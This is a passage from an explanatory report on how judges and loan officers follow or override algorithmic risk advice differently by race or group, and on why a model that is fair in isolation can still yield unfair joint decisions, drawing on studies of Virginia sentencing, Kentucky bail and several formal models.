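In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk tool to help judges identify people convicted of felonies who were unlikely to reoffend and could stay out of prison. Ge and colleagues used 22,433 sentencing events from 2000 to 2004 to ask what would have happened if the judges had received different advice. They included only white and black defendants with drug, larceny or fraud offences and no history of violence.

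Ge and colleagues used the 15,106 events from before the tool's launch to see how each judge sentenced without it. They counted a decision as favourable if the sentencing guidelines recommended prison and the judge gave six months or less in jail, or if the guidelines recommended jail and the judge gave no time at all. Equality of opportunity requires that defendants who would not be convicted of another felony within three years of release get favourable decisions at the same rate whatever their race. The researchers used the 7,327 events from 2003 and 2004 to estimate which kinds of defendant each judge had followed the tool for. They then replaced the tool's advice with that of three other models and calculated the joint decisions for 170 judges.

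The most accurate model, built with no fairness requirement, widened the racial gap for 54 per cent of judges. A conventionally fair model, built to be as accurate as possible while satisfying equality of opportunity, improved fairness and accuracy on average, but it widened the gap for 14 per cent of judges and reduced accuracy for 27 per cent. The compliance-robust model narrowed the gap for almost every judge. The gap widened slightly for two judges, probably because of estimation error.

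Ge and colleagues looked more closely at 21 judges whose gaps widened under the conventionally fair model, the most accurate model and the state's own tool. Like the officer in the second row of the table above, these judges were more likely to follow lenient advice for the group they already treated better, which was white defendants.

The simulation makes the strong assumption that judges' compliance would not change with the model. A judge who followed the state's tool for a certain kind of defendant would follow the new model for the same kind of defendant, whatever it recommended. But a judge may have accepted the old advice because it was lenient, or because it matched what the judge already intended, and might reject different advice about the same person. The 14 per cent figure depends on this assumption, though the guarantee for the compliance-robust model does not. No judge ever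 saw the corrected model, and the compliance patterns come from a tool that had not been corrected in this way. The figure is best read as an illustration that a fair model can backfire for a minority of judges while helping on average.

The robust model would also be awkward to use. Ge and colleagues built a separate version for each judge, because the limits on what it may recommend depend on that judge's unaided decisions. Two judges could therefore receive different advice about the same defendant. When a combination of characteristics had not appeared in the earlier data, the model returned its estimate of what the judge would have decided without advice.

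### What the guarantee costs

In the example, when the officer follows the 80 per cent model's advice only for group 1, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, but nobody is worse off. Group 0's qualified applicants get loans at the same rate as before, and more of group 1's qualified applicants get them. When the officer follows the 60 per cent model's advice only for group 1, the gap halves because the officer refuses more qualified people in that group, and no one gains. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to.

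In every row of the table, at least as many qualified people in each group are approved under the 80 per cent model as under the 60 per cent model. A bank that cared about how applicants fare would therefore choose the 80 per cent model, but one that cared only about never widening the gap would choose the 60 per cent model. The case for the 60 per cent model is stronger where approvals are limited, since extra approvals in group 1 could then use up money that would have gone to group 0, and where people compete with one another, as they do for jobs, because a gain for one group can hurt the other's prospects.

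The third condition can also suppress good advice. If an officer wrongly refuses a certain type of applicant in group 1, a compliance-robust model may not recommend approving more of them. Ge and colleagues give the example of women in Virginia aged 40 to 50 who faced drug charges, were not first offenders and were recommended for prison under the guidelines. For the white women among them, the robust model imitated the judge's own policy, so its advice would not correct a judge who was too harsh on them.

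Meeting the conditions may require different outputs for people who differ only in group. A group-blind model gives both groups the same score for each type of applicant. If the officer favours group 1 overall, that score is safe only if it is at most the officer's approval rate for that type in group 1 and at least the rate in group 0. Suppose the officer nevertheless approves self-employed applicants 45 per cent of the time in group 1 and 55 per cent in group 0. A safe score would then have to be both at most 45 per cent and at least 55 per cent, which is impossible. A group-aware model could meet the conditions by giving the groups different scores, but in the United States it could be challenged as disparate treatment, as could the corrected bail algorithm of Arnold and colleagues.

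The guarantee also depends on a good estimate of how officers decide without the model. If the estimate for each kind of applicant can be wrong by up to ε, the joint gap can exceed the officer's true gap by as much as 4ε. Each group's approval rate can be off by ε, so each gap can be off by 2ε, and the calculation uses both the joint gap and the officer's own. With errors of three percentage points, a model that passed the test could widen the gap by 12 points. Estimates also go out of date, and once officers work with a model every day, the bank no longer sees what they would decide without it.

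Planning for every possible pattern of compliance is cautious, perhaps too cautious. A bank could instead predict how its officers will respond and design the advice accordingly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) assumes that a recommendation can only move people towards the action it recommends, and compares algorithms built on different assumptions about compliance. The algorithm that performed best was built on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are uncertain. The algorithms were designed to improve decisions in general, so the comparison does not show that this approach would narrow a gap between groups. It does suggest that a bank with some knowledge of its officers need not plan for the most harmful pattern of compliance, though if it predicts their behaviour wrongly, it loses the guarantee that planning for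 every pattern provides.

A bank whose gap grows after it adopts a model also has to find out why. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy brief from Queen's University in Canada, warns that a wider disparity after adoption does not by itself show where the unfairness comes from. In the 80 per cent example, it comes from how the officer uses the model. Correcting the model's recommendations for bias again would change nothing, because they are already equal.

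### Why an unprejudiced officer might discriminate

Ge and colleagues take the compliance function as given and do not ask why an officer would follow advice for one group and not the other. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, show that this can happen even without prejudice. The model's fairness can itself give an officer who cares only about whether loans get repaid a reason to treat the same recommendation differently by group.

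The lending example has 200 applicants, with 60 repayers in group A and 40 in group B. The bank corrects its model to have equal error rates, so that it recommends 75 per cent of repayers and 25 per cent of defaulters in each group. In group A, it recommends 45 repayers and 10 defaulters, so a recommended applicant has an 82 per cent chance of repaying. In group B, it recommends 30 repayers and 15 defaulters, so the same recommendation implies only a 67 per cent chance.

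The reason is visible in the odds. For any group,

odds that a recommended applicant repays = odds that any applicant in the group repays × (share of repayers recommended ÷ share of defaulters recommended).

Because the error rates are equal, the last factor is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for both groups. The odds before the recommendation are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in group A and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in group B. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 4.5 and 2, which correspond to the 82 and 67 per cent.

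Morgan and Pass turn this difference into a game with two actions, Risky and Safe. In the bank's version, Risky means lending, which is worth 1 to the officer if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. Safe means refusing, which has a fixed payoff between the two groups' chances of repayment, say 0.74. For a recommended applicant in group A, lending is worth 0.82 on average, so the officer lends. In group B it is worth 0.67, so the officer refuses. If the officer also refuses everyone the model does not recommend, 75 per cent of repayers in group A get loans and none in group B do, even though the model treated the groups identically. An officer who treated both groups the same would earn less than possible from at least one of them. Morgan and Pass calculate that such an officer loses least by tossing a coin for each recommended applicant.

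A classifier is rationally fair if, whatever the payoffs, the person using it never gains significantly by taking group into account. A theorem shows that a rationally fair model can have equal error rates across groups only if the outcome is nearly equally common in each group or the model predicts perfectly. In the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS, 56 per cent of black defendants and 42 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and the predictions were imperfect, so neither exception applies.

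Only an officer who requires a chance of repayment between 67 and 82 per cent has a reason to treat recommended applicants differently by group. An officer who accepts 60 per cent will lend to everyone the model recommends, and one who requires 90 per cent will lend to none of them. The officer must also know the groups' repayment rates and be willing to use them, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. If officers act on the recommendation alone, error rates stay equal across the groups whatever rule the officers apply, even a random one.

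### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Overriding is one case of a more general problem, which is whether decision rules that are each fair in isolation stay fair when combined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study this problem in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of a good outcome.

In Dwork and Ilvento's central example, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The household-goods advertiser bids for the first person with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, because the first is more likely to buy. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. If the household-goods advertiser always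 wins when both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40 and the second with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for practically any two tasks, rules that are fair separately can produce unfair results together in this way, and that no method of choosing between competing bids always prevents it.

As a remedy, they propose picking one advertiser at random and letting only that one decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people would see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, but people would see fewer advertisements overall.

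Another of their examples is closer to the bank's case, because a good outcome requires two decisions in a row. A university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can pay the tuition, five need help with a quarter of it, and three need all of it. The financial aid office has little money and gives each student the same chance of a full package, say one half. The two who can pay will certainly attend, while each of the other eight has a one-half chance of attending. Each office treated the students equally, but whether the combined result is fair depends on a standard that neither office used.

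Group measures can fail too, sometimes when there is no cause for concern. Suppose that every repayer in one group has a 75 per cent chance of approval, while in another group half are certain of approval and half have a 50 per cent chance. Both groups average 75 per cent. If everyone applies to two banks that use the same model, 93.75 per cent of the first group's repayers and 87.5 per cent of the second's get at least one loan. The groups now differ, although no two people's chances have moved further apart. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing a system's parts without understanding the system cannot show whether the whole is fair or unfair.

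None of these examples includes an officer who overrides a model, so they apply to joint decisions only by analogy. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) comes closer, with a hiring process in which one stage chooses whom to interview and the next chooses whom to hire. It identifies a case in which equality of opportunity is preserved. If each stage passes deserving candidates at the same rate in every group, their overall chance of being hired is also the same, because the rates multiply. For example, if the first stage passes 80 per cent of the deserving candidates in each group and the second hires 75 per cent of those, then 60 per cent of the deserving candidates in each group get the job.

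Two fair stages make a fair process only if both judge people by the same standard. An interview screen may select for good résumés, but some people who would do the job well have poor ones because nobody taught them how to write one. Say that 90 of 100 capable applicants in one group have good résumés, and 60 of 100 in the other. A screen that passes every good résumé and no others is fair by its own standard. If the manager then hires half of the capable people interviewed from each group, the first group gets 45 jobs and the second gets 30. The manager treated capable interviewees equally, but the screen had already rejected 10 capable applicants from the first group and 40 from the second.

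A later stage can also undo a correction completely. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally likely to be qualified, competing for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Without a correction, 18 majority and 2 minority applicants would be expected to get interviews. The designers think the process is biased and triple minority applicants' relative chance of an interview, which changes the expected numbers to 15 and 5. If the people who do the hiring then choose minority interviewees at about a third of the majority rate, the expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority, the same as if neither stage had favored either group.

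Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that a process with two individually fair stages can still be unfair, with no general limit on how unfair, and that naive auditing can miss systematic unfairness. To guarantee a fair result, the stages must be designed to depend on one another in some way, though the later stage can keep some flexibility. The people who correct the bank's model therefore need to know something about how the bank's officers decide.

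## Whether hiding group membership from the model reduces disparities

A bank that removes group membership from its model's inputs usually can't hide it from its loan officers, who meet the applicants or read their names. Gillis and colleagues show that this matters when an officer believes that two groups differ more than they really do. The officer learns nothing about the difference from a group-blind prediction, so the false belief carries over into the decisions, whereas a group-aware prediction can correct the belief.

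### How a false belief survives

Some applicants look the same to the model except for their group, and the officer has to predict what percentage of the loan each will pay back. In the bank's records, borrowers like these paid back an average of 91 per cent in group A and 89 per cent in group B, a gap of 2 points. The officer believes the averages are 91 and 81, a gap of 10.

The group-blind model pools two equally large groups and predicts 90 for everyone. The officer had expected an overall average of 86, and so raises the estimate for each group. But the officer has no reason to change the gap between the two estimates, because group averages of 95 and 85 would give the same overall average as 91 and 89.

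A group-aware model predicts 91 for group A and 89 for group B. In the simplest version of Gillis and colleagues' model, the officer combines each prediction with the earlier belief about that group, giving the prediction a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = w × prediction + (1 − w) × earlier belief.

Subtracting group B's estimate from group A's gives

gap in estimates = w × gap in the data + (1 − w) × gap the officer believed in.

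If w is 0.75, the new gap is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points. With the blind model, the officer applies the same weight to the overall average, which moves from 86 to 89, but still places group A 5 points above it and group B 5 points below, a gap of 10 points.

| Who estimates | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 91 | 81 | 10 |
| Blind model alone | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Aware model alone | 91 | 89 | 2 |
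| Officer with the blind model | 94 | 84 | 10 |
| Officer with the aware model | 91 | 87 | 4 |

The blind model leaves a larger gap than the other model once an officer uses them, but an auditor who tested only the models would prefer the blind one because it has no gap on its own.

The weight depends on how much data the bank has:

w = mτ² ÷ (mτ² + σ²).

Here m is the number of past borrowers in each group, σ is how much individual repayments vary, and τ is how unsure the officer is about each group's average. With m = 75, σ = 10 and τ = 2, w is 300/400, or 0.75. With 300 borrowers in each group, w rises to 0.92 and the gap falls to 2.6 points. If τ is 0, the officer is certain about the averages, and more data does not reduce the gap.

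These formulas assume bell-shaped distributions and an officer equally unsure about both groups. Gillis and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. Suppose the officer would still believe in a gap of at least δ after learning the overall average, and the true gap is smaller than δ but not negative. Then, with enough data, the aware prediction almost always brings the officer's gap below δ, but the blind prediction does not. The exception is an officer whose belief no evidence could change.

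When an officer decides, hiding group membership from the model makes the estimates in the table both less accurate and less equal. With the blind model, the officer is 3 points too high for group A and 5 too low for group B. With the aware model, the officer is right about group A and only 2 points too low for group B. The table fits the description of a tradeoff between accuracy and equality only for the models alone, where the blind model is one point out for each group and the aware model is right about both.

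Ignoring the group doesn't always make a model less accurate, even when the model is used alone. Each group's average is based on fewer cases than a pooled average, so pooling gives better predictions when the true gap between groups is below 2σ/√n, where n is the total number of past borrowers. With 150 borrowers and σ = 10, that threshold is about 1.6 points.

The aware model narrows the gap only because the officer exaggerated it. An officer who believed the groups were equal would leave a gap of 0 with the blind model and 1.5 with the aware one. A bank therefore needs to know what its officers believe before it can tell which model will leave the smaller gap.

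### Predicting mathematics scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles of people who had answered six mathematics questions in an earlier study, and guessed how well each had done. The profiles gave age, gender and whether the person had a four-year college degree. Participants earned more money for more accurate guesses.

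Participants also saw an average score from other test-takers. Depending on the condition, the average covered all other test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education. Each average had a gender-blind version and a version calculated separately for men and women. This design directly tests a fairness intervention by comparing people who use a gender-blind aid with people who use a gender-aware one. A European experiment with recruiters and lenders also used group-blind models.

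With the blind averages, participants guessed that women had done worse than men, although the women had done better. With the separate averages, their guesses for women and men did not differ detectably. As in the lending example, the averages showed the opposite pattern. The blind averages were balanced, and the separate ones were higher for women.

The researchers had chosen 12 women and 12 men with matching ages and education, although fewer women than men in the earlier study had degrees. For the results above, they weighted the profiles to reflect the actual mix in that study. Without the weights, participants who saw blind averages rated women about the same as similar men, so a belief that women are bad at mathematics doesn't fully explain the results.

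Education and age relate to scores differently for each gender. Educated women, particularly older ones, did much better than educated men. Participants who did not know this underrated these women, and the separate averages led them to raise their guesses for women.

Whether the separate averages reduced the disparity depends on how one measures it. In the real mix of test-takers, they closed the gap between the guesses for women and men. Among women and men of similar age and education, they opened a gap in women's favour, but brought the guesses closer to the actual scores. The result supports the claim that people can correct a false belief when given group-aware information but fail to correct it when given blind information. It is weaker evidence about open prejudice, which the experiment did not find.

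In the 2023 version of their paper, the researchers called these results preliminary. In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, Gillis and colleagues wrote that the experiment "confirms" that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. They added that leaving them out may increase disparities "in certain contexts", a reasonable qualification because the result changes with the weighting.

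People may also react simply to knowing that a model ignores gender. Wömmel (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, registered an experiment to isolate this reaction. Participants estimate each of eight workers' chances of scoring in the top half on a mathematics and science quiz, see an algorithm's predictions, revise their estimates and then decide whom to hire. Only the list of inputs changes between conditions. The predictions stay the same because gender does not help to predict the scores. One version omits gender and another omits whether the worker was born in an odd or even month, which separates a reaction to missing gender from a reaction to any missing input. The registration predates the end of the experiment and contains no results.

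### Officers who are prejudiced rather than mistaken

Gillis and colleagues assume that the officer wants to be accurate, but some officers may know the facts and still prefer to lend to group A. Suppose an officer correctly believes that the gap in repayment is 2 points, but dislikes lending to group B and treats its applicants as if the gap were 10. A group-aware prediction would confirm the 2-point gap without changing the officer's dislike, so the officer would act on a gap of 10 whether the model was blind or aware. Paying participants for accuracy, as in the mathematics experiment, gives them a reason to set such preferences aside.

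A better predictive model can make this kind of bias more harmful to some applicants. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows how, using a formal model of lending. White and minority applicants have the same distribution of default risk, and the predictions are right on average but noisy. The loan officer adds 0.10 to the predicted risk of every minority applicant, then refuses anyone whose risk appears to be above 0.50, so minority applicants face a cut-off of 0.40.

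If predictions were perfect, the officer would approve a white applicant whose true risk is 0.45 and refuse a minority applicant with the same risk. When predictions are noisy, some of these minority applicants get a prediction below 0.40 by chance and receive a loan. Khan calls them "saved by randomness". With a more precise model, fewer of them would receive loans this way.

The table shows this for normally distributed errors. Each figure is how many percentage points more likely a white applicant is to be approved than a minority applicant with the same true risk.

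| True risk | Standard error 0.10 | Standard error 0.05 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 38 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

More precise predictions help minority applicants with a risk of 0.35, whom the officer would approve if the predictions were perfect. They also close the gap at a risk of 0.55, but only because the officer ends up refusing everyone at that level. For applicants whose risk is between the two cut-offs, better predictions either increase discrimination or leave it unchanged, whatever the distribution of risks.

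More precise predictions can raise or lower total discrimination. If applicants are spread evenly across all levels of risk, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out unless the original predictions were very noisy. The total rises when many applicants have risks between the cut-offs and can fall when few do. For example, when Khan sets the main cut-off at 0.25, greater precision can reduce total discrimination if applicants' risks cluster around 0.50, but increases it if they cluster near 0.20. The change is larger when the officer is more biased or the original predictions were noisier.

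The extra 0.10 can come from dislike or from a false belief that minority applicants default more often. An officer with the false belief adds it because the model does not use race and so, the officer thinks, misses a difference in risk. A group-aware model would show this officer that the groups' risks are the same, and by Gillis and colleagues' argument the penalty should then shrink. A penalty that comes from dislike would not change. Khan assumes that the penalty stays fixed for some time after the bank adopts a new model, because officers get little feedback and do not know how the model works. If they learned quickly, the effect of a false belief would fade.

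Khan's model is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens in real banks. But it adds another possible cause to check when a gap widens after a bank adopts a model. If the officers' penalty is the cause, Khan suggests limiting their discretion.

### When the records are biased or the law forbids the input

A group-aware model can correct an officer's belief only if the bank's records are closer to the truth than that belief is. Suppose the true gap is 2 points, but the records show 14 because of past unfair treatment. With w = 0.75, an officer who starts out believing the gap is 10 points ends up believing it is 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. The blind model does less damage in this case because it leaves the officer's belief at 10.

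Prejudice in past decisions can push a model's predictions in either direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) illustrates this with police searches. If an algorithm learns to predict whom officers will search, its predictions become less favourable to African Americans as the police become more biased. If it instead predicts what a search will find, and learns only from people the police did search, its predictions become more favourable to African Americans, because biased officers search them on weaker grounds and find less. A bank would likewise need to check whether its model learned from loan officers' past approvals or from borrowers' repayments.

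Past wages are another record that may contain discrimination. Chiplunkar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, describe a trial on a job platform that suggests wages to employers. The trial covered only postings that asked for women. Some employers got suggestions from the usual algorithm, which takes gender into account, others got suggestions based on men's postings, and a third group got none. If employers have underpaid women in the past, the usual algorithm would suggest that new employers underpay them too. The trial could have shown whether employers offer women more when the suggestion ignores gender, but the company dropped it after a one-month pilot, and the registration reports no effects.

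Even with sound records, a lender may not be allowed to use a group-aware model. Khan cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a law that restricts the use of race in credit scoring. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that where discrimination law bans the use of a characteristic, the ban should hold even if the characteristic is predictive. A lender under such a ban could still tell its officers how small the gap in its records is, without adding race to anyone's score. That might correct a false belief, but it could also encourage officers to consider race, which the law may also forbid.

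The lender could instead try to hide group membership from its officers too, so that they cannot apply false beliefs about a group to an applicant. However, the Amsterdam School of Economics' *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes a hiring study by Hagai Rabinovitch, Linh Vu and Shaul Shalvi, whose results suggest that concealing gender or race can make hiring less fair. One possible reason is that people who don't know an applicant's group cannot adjust for bias in the other information they see.

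## Whether judges override advice differently by race

Many American courts have used risk scores for years, and researchers have compared how judges treat black and white defendants with the same score. The courts in these studies used ordinary risk tools, not models corrected for bias. The studies can show whether judges follow advice differently by race, which could undo a correction, but they cannot show how much of a correction would remain.

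### Kentucky's advice on money bail

In Kentucky, a court officer scores each arrested person's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve-question checklist that officers used from March 2011. A defendant gets 7 points for a new charge while another case is pending, 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions and 2 for having no verified local address, which add up to 11 if all three apply. Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day, the officer phones a judge and describes the case, giving the risk band but not the score. The judge decides in a few minutes.

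A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, meaning without a deposit. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring, but it required judges to consider the risk band, which had been optional. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law sought a big change, since about 90 per cent of cases fell into the low or moderate band but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent.

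Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to measure how judges responded to the recommendations. With high-risk defendants as the comparison group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants for whom judges set no money bail, as recommended, rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent. The rise would have been 69 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but they still overrode it about half the time.

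Albright's earlier drafts put the effect of the recommendation at roughly 50 per cent, a rise of 15 points from 31 per cent. The April 2025 version puts the effect at 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the cut-off, because some judges may have started to hear the risk band only when the law required it. To separate the two effects, Albright compares defendants just below the cut-off of 14 with those just above it. Before the law, the two groups had different risk bands but neither had a recommendation, and those just below were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail. After the law, the difference was 12.7 points. The recommendation therefore added at most 6.2 points, about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate for defendants who scored 14. Judges seem to have used the bands in about 80 per cent of cases before the law, and allowing for the other 20 per cent could lower the estimate to 4.6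 points.

White defendants seem to have benefited more. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. Comparing identical scores rules out the explanation that black defendants were nearer the top of the moderate band. But the main text of the 2025 paper estimates the effect only for all defendants together, so there is less published evidence for the racial difference than for the overall effect.

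A higher override rate for black defendants also doesn't prove that the advice widened the racial gap in release rates. Suppose judges used to release 40 per cent of white defendants and 20 per cent of black defendants with the same score, and then a tool recommended releasing everyone with that score.

| | White released | Black released | Gap | Overrides, white | Overrides, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
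| Before the advice | 40% | 20% | 20 points | – | – |
| After, first case | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 40% | 50% |
| After, second case | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 40% | 70% |

In both cases, judges override the advice more for black defendants, but the gap halves in the first case and grows by half in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing these decisions with those made before the advice.

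### Virginia before and after its risk score

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared how judges overrode advice by defendants' race, for the Virginia sentencing tool on which Ge and colleagues based their simulation. The tool recommends diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for defendants who score below a cut-off. The score takes account of age but not race, though black defendants still score higher on average.

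Judges responded to the tool. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants it recommended for diversion. Garrett and Monahan also found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about its value.

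To measure the tool's effect on racial disparity, Stevenson and Doleac took the change in sentences after the tool was introduced for defendants whose offences it covered, and subtracted the change for defendants whose offences it did not cover. The subtraction removes trends that affected all sentencing in the state. They then compared the results for black and white defendants.

They found no detectable change in racial disparity statewide. The *Online Appendix* to the published version, dated 2023, gives estimates based on six years of data. The estimated change in black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to white defendants' is close to zero. Black defendants' sentences grew by an estimated 6 per cent relative to white defendants' sentences, but the margin of error runs from about 2 per cent shorter to 15 per cent longer. The tool may have had no effect on the gap in sentence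 length, or it may have widened it moderately.

In the courts that used the tool most, however, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparity increased. These were the courts of the judges whose decisions changed most sharply at the cut-off. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent white defendants and received sentences 17 per cent longer. Part of the increase came from black defendants' higher scores, and part came from overrides, because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. This result covers only a subset of courts, so it deserves less confidence than the statewide one, but it is still worrying for anyone who hopes to reduce disparity by persuading judges to take an ordinary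 tool more seriously.

Judges overrode advice in the opposite direction for young defendants, to protect them. Defendants under 23 have high scores because young people reoffend more. After Virginia adopted the tool, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, and the increases were 15 points and 53 per cent. Judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so despite the scores.

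In the same exercise, the result for race depends on what "full compliance" means. The tool recommends some defendants for alternatives to incarceration but doesn't specify sentences for the rest. In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac try four additional rules for assigning those sentences. Depending on the rule, black defendants' sentences grow by up to 18 per cent relative to white defendants' or shrink by 7 per cent. Young defendants' relative chance of incarceration rises under all four, by between 8 and 16 percentage points. This may be why the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), lists longer sentences for young people as a drawback of strict adherence and doesn't mention race. The 2019 abstract had reported that racial disparity didn't change statewide but increased in the most responsive courts.

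A second study of Virginia, by the management researcher Yi-Jen Ho, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges declined it more often for black defendants, who received 6 per cent fewer alternative punishments than similar white defendants and jail terms averaging a month longer. This does not contradict Stevenson and Doleac, because Ho compares black and white defendants who got the same advice, while Stevenson and Doleac ask whether the gap grew after judges began receiving advice. Virginia's judges already sentenced black defendants more severely before they had a tool.

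Ge and colleagues were also more critical of Virginia's tool than Stevenson and Doleac, because they found judges whose racial gaps widened under it. They calculated a separate gap for each judge and counted only defendants who would not go on to reoffend, whereas Stevenson and Doleac averaged over all judges and all eligible defendants. If the gap grows by 5 points for half the judges and shrinks by 5 for the rest, the average stays the same, but many defendants face a judge who has become less even-handed.

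### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge may have a good reason to treat two people with the same score differently. One may have a job to return to, and the other may have threatened a witness. To tell whether overrides are justified, we need to know whether they improve decisions, but in bail cases we can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the people the decision-maker selected, here the released defendants.

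*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants as that judge. Otherwise, a strict judge would look skilful merely for jailing more people, since people in jail cannot miss court.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. An algorithm releasing the same number would choose the 70 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of those people, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigns cases almost at random, we can estimate this from the results of more lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues did. Suppose the misconduct rate was 14 per cent for judges who released 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants,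 and 16 per cent for judges who released 90 per cent. Extending that line to a judge who releases all of them gives 18 per cent. The algorithm's misconduct rate would therefore have been 18 per cent, so the judge's overrides raised the rate by 2 percentage points.

The last step is the weak point because it assumes that the line continues in the same direction. Angelova and colleagues tried other ways of extending it, as well as a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and calculates upper and lower limits for everyone else, and got similar results.

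On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and their overrides improved both accuracy and fairness.

These two sets of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that only counted overrides could not tell the two sets apart. The proposal to log and investigate overrides, which appeals to people who would correct the model first, would therefore need to record what happened afterwards and estimate what would have happened if the people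 who stayed in jail had been released.

The better judges differed from the others in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each judge's decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed their own imitations, so the information beyond those facts was helping them. The others did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise to their decisions. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

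The study scores judges only on misconduct before trial. That is fair in bail cases, where judges must by law consider nothing else. A sentencing judge can have other legitimate aims, and the same test would count some decisions that serve those aims as errors.

### What people do with a score outside court

Judges know things that do not appear in court data, so researchers studying them can never fully rule out a hidden reason for an override. An experiment can rule this out because participants see only what the researchers provide. In Green and Chen's online experiment, participants predicted defendants' risk with the help of a risk assessment. When the assessment suggested a higher risk than they had in mind, it influenced them 25.9 per cent more strongly if the defendant was black. For example, a suggestion that raised a prediction about a white defendant by 10 points would raise a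 prediction about a black defendant by about 12.6.

Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to deviate from the assessment towards higher risk when the defendant was black. If they did this in 20 of every 100 predictions about white defendants, they would do it in about 27 of every 100 about black defendants. So the assessment influenced participants more when it raised their estimate of a black defendant's risk, and less when it would have kept that estimate down. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it was.

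The participants were lay people making predictions on a screen. They had not heard lawyers argue, no appeal court could reverse them, and their predictions did not send anyone to jail. Judges might be more careful, or have firmer habits that a score cannot change. The percentages should not be applied to courtrooms, though the direction of the effect matches what Albright found in Kentucky and Ho in Virginia.

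Professional training may not fully prevent uneven responses. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* describes an experiment that gave real judges one of four versions of a drug case. The defendant was either relatively poor or affluent, and the file either included risk information or did not. Albright cites this experiment as evidence that decision-makers may respond to algorithms differently depending on a defendant's socioeconomic status. Because the experiment varied wealth and not race, it better supports the claim that responses depend on the defendant's background than the claim that they depend on race.

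### Bias, private information, goals and blame

Racial bias is the most obvious explanation for what happened in Kentucky and Virginia, and there is independent evidence that it affects judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions. They find both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use a group's average as a guide to the individual.

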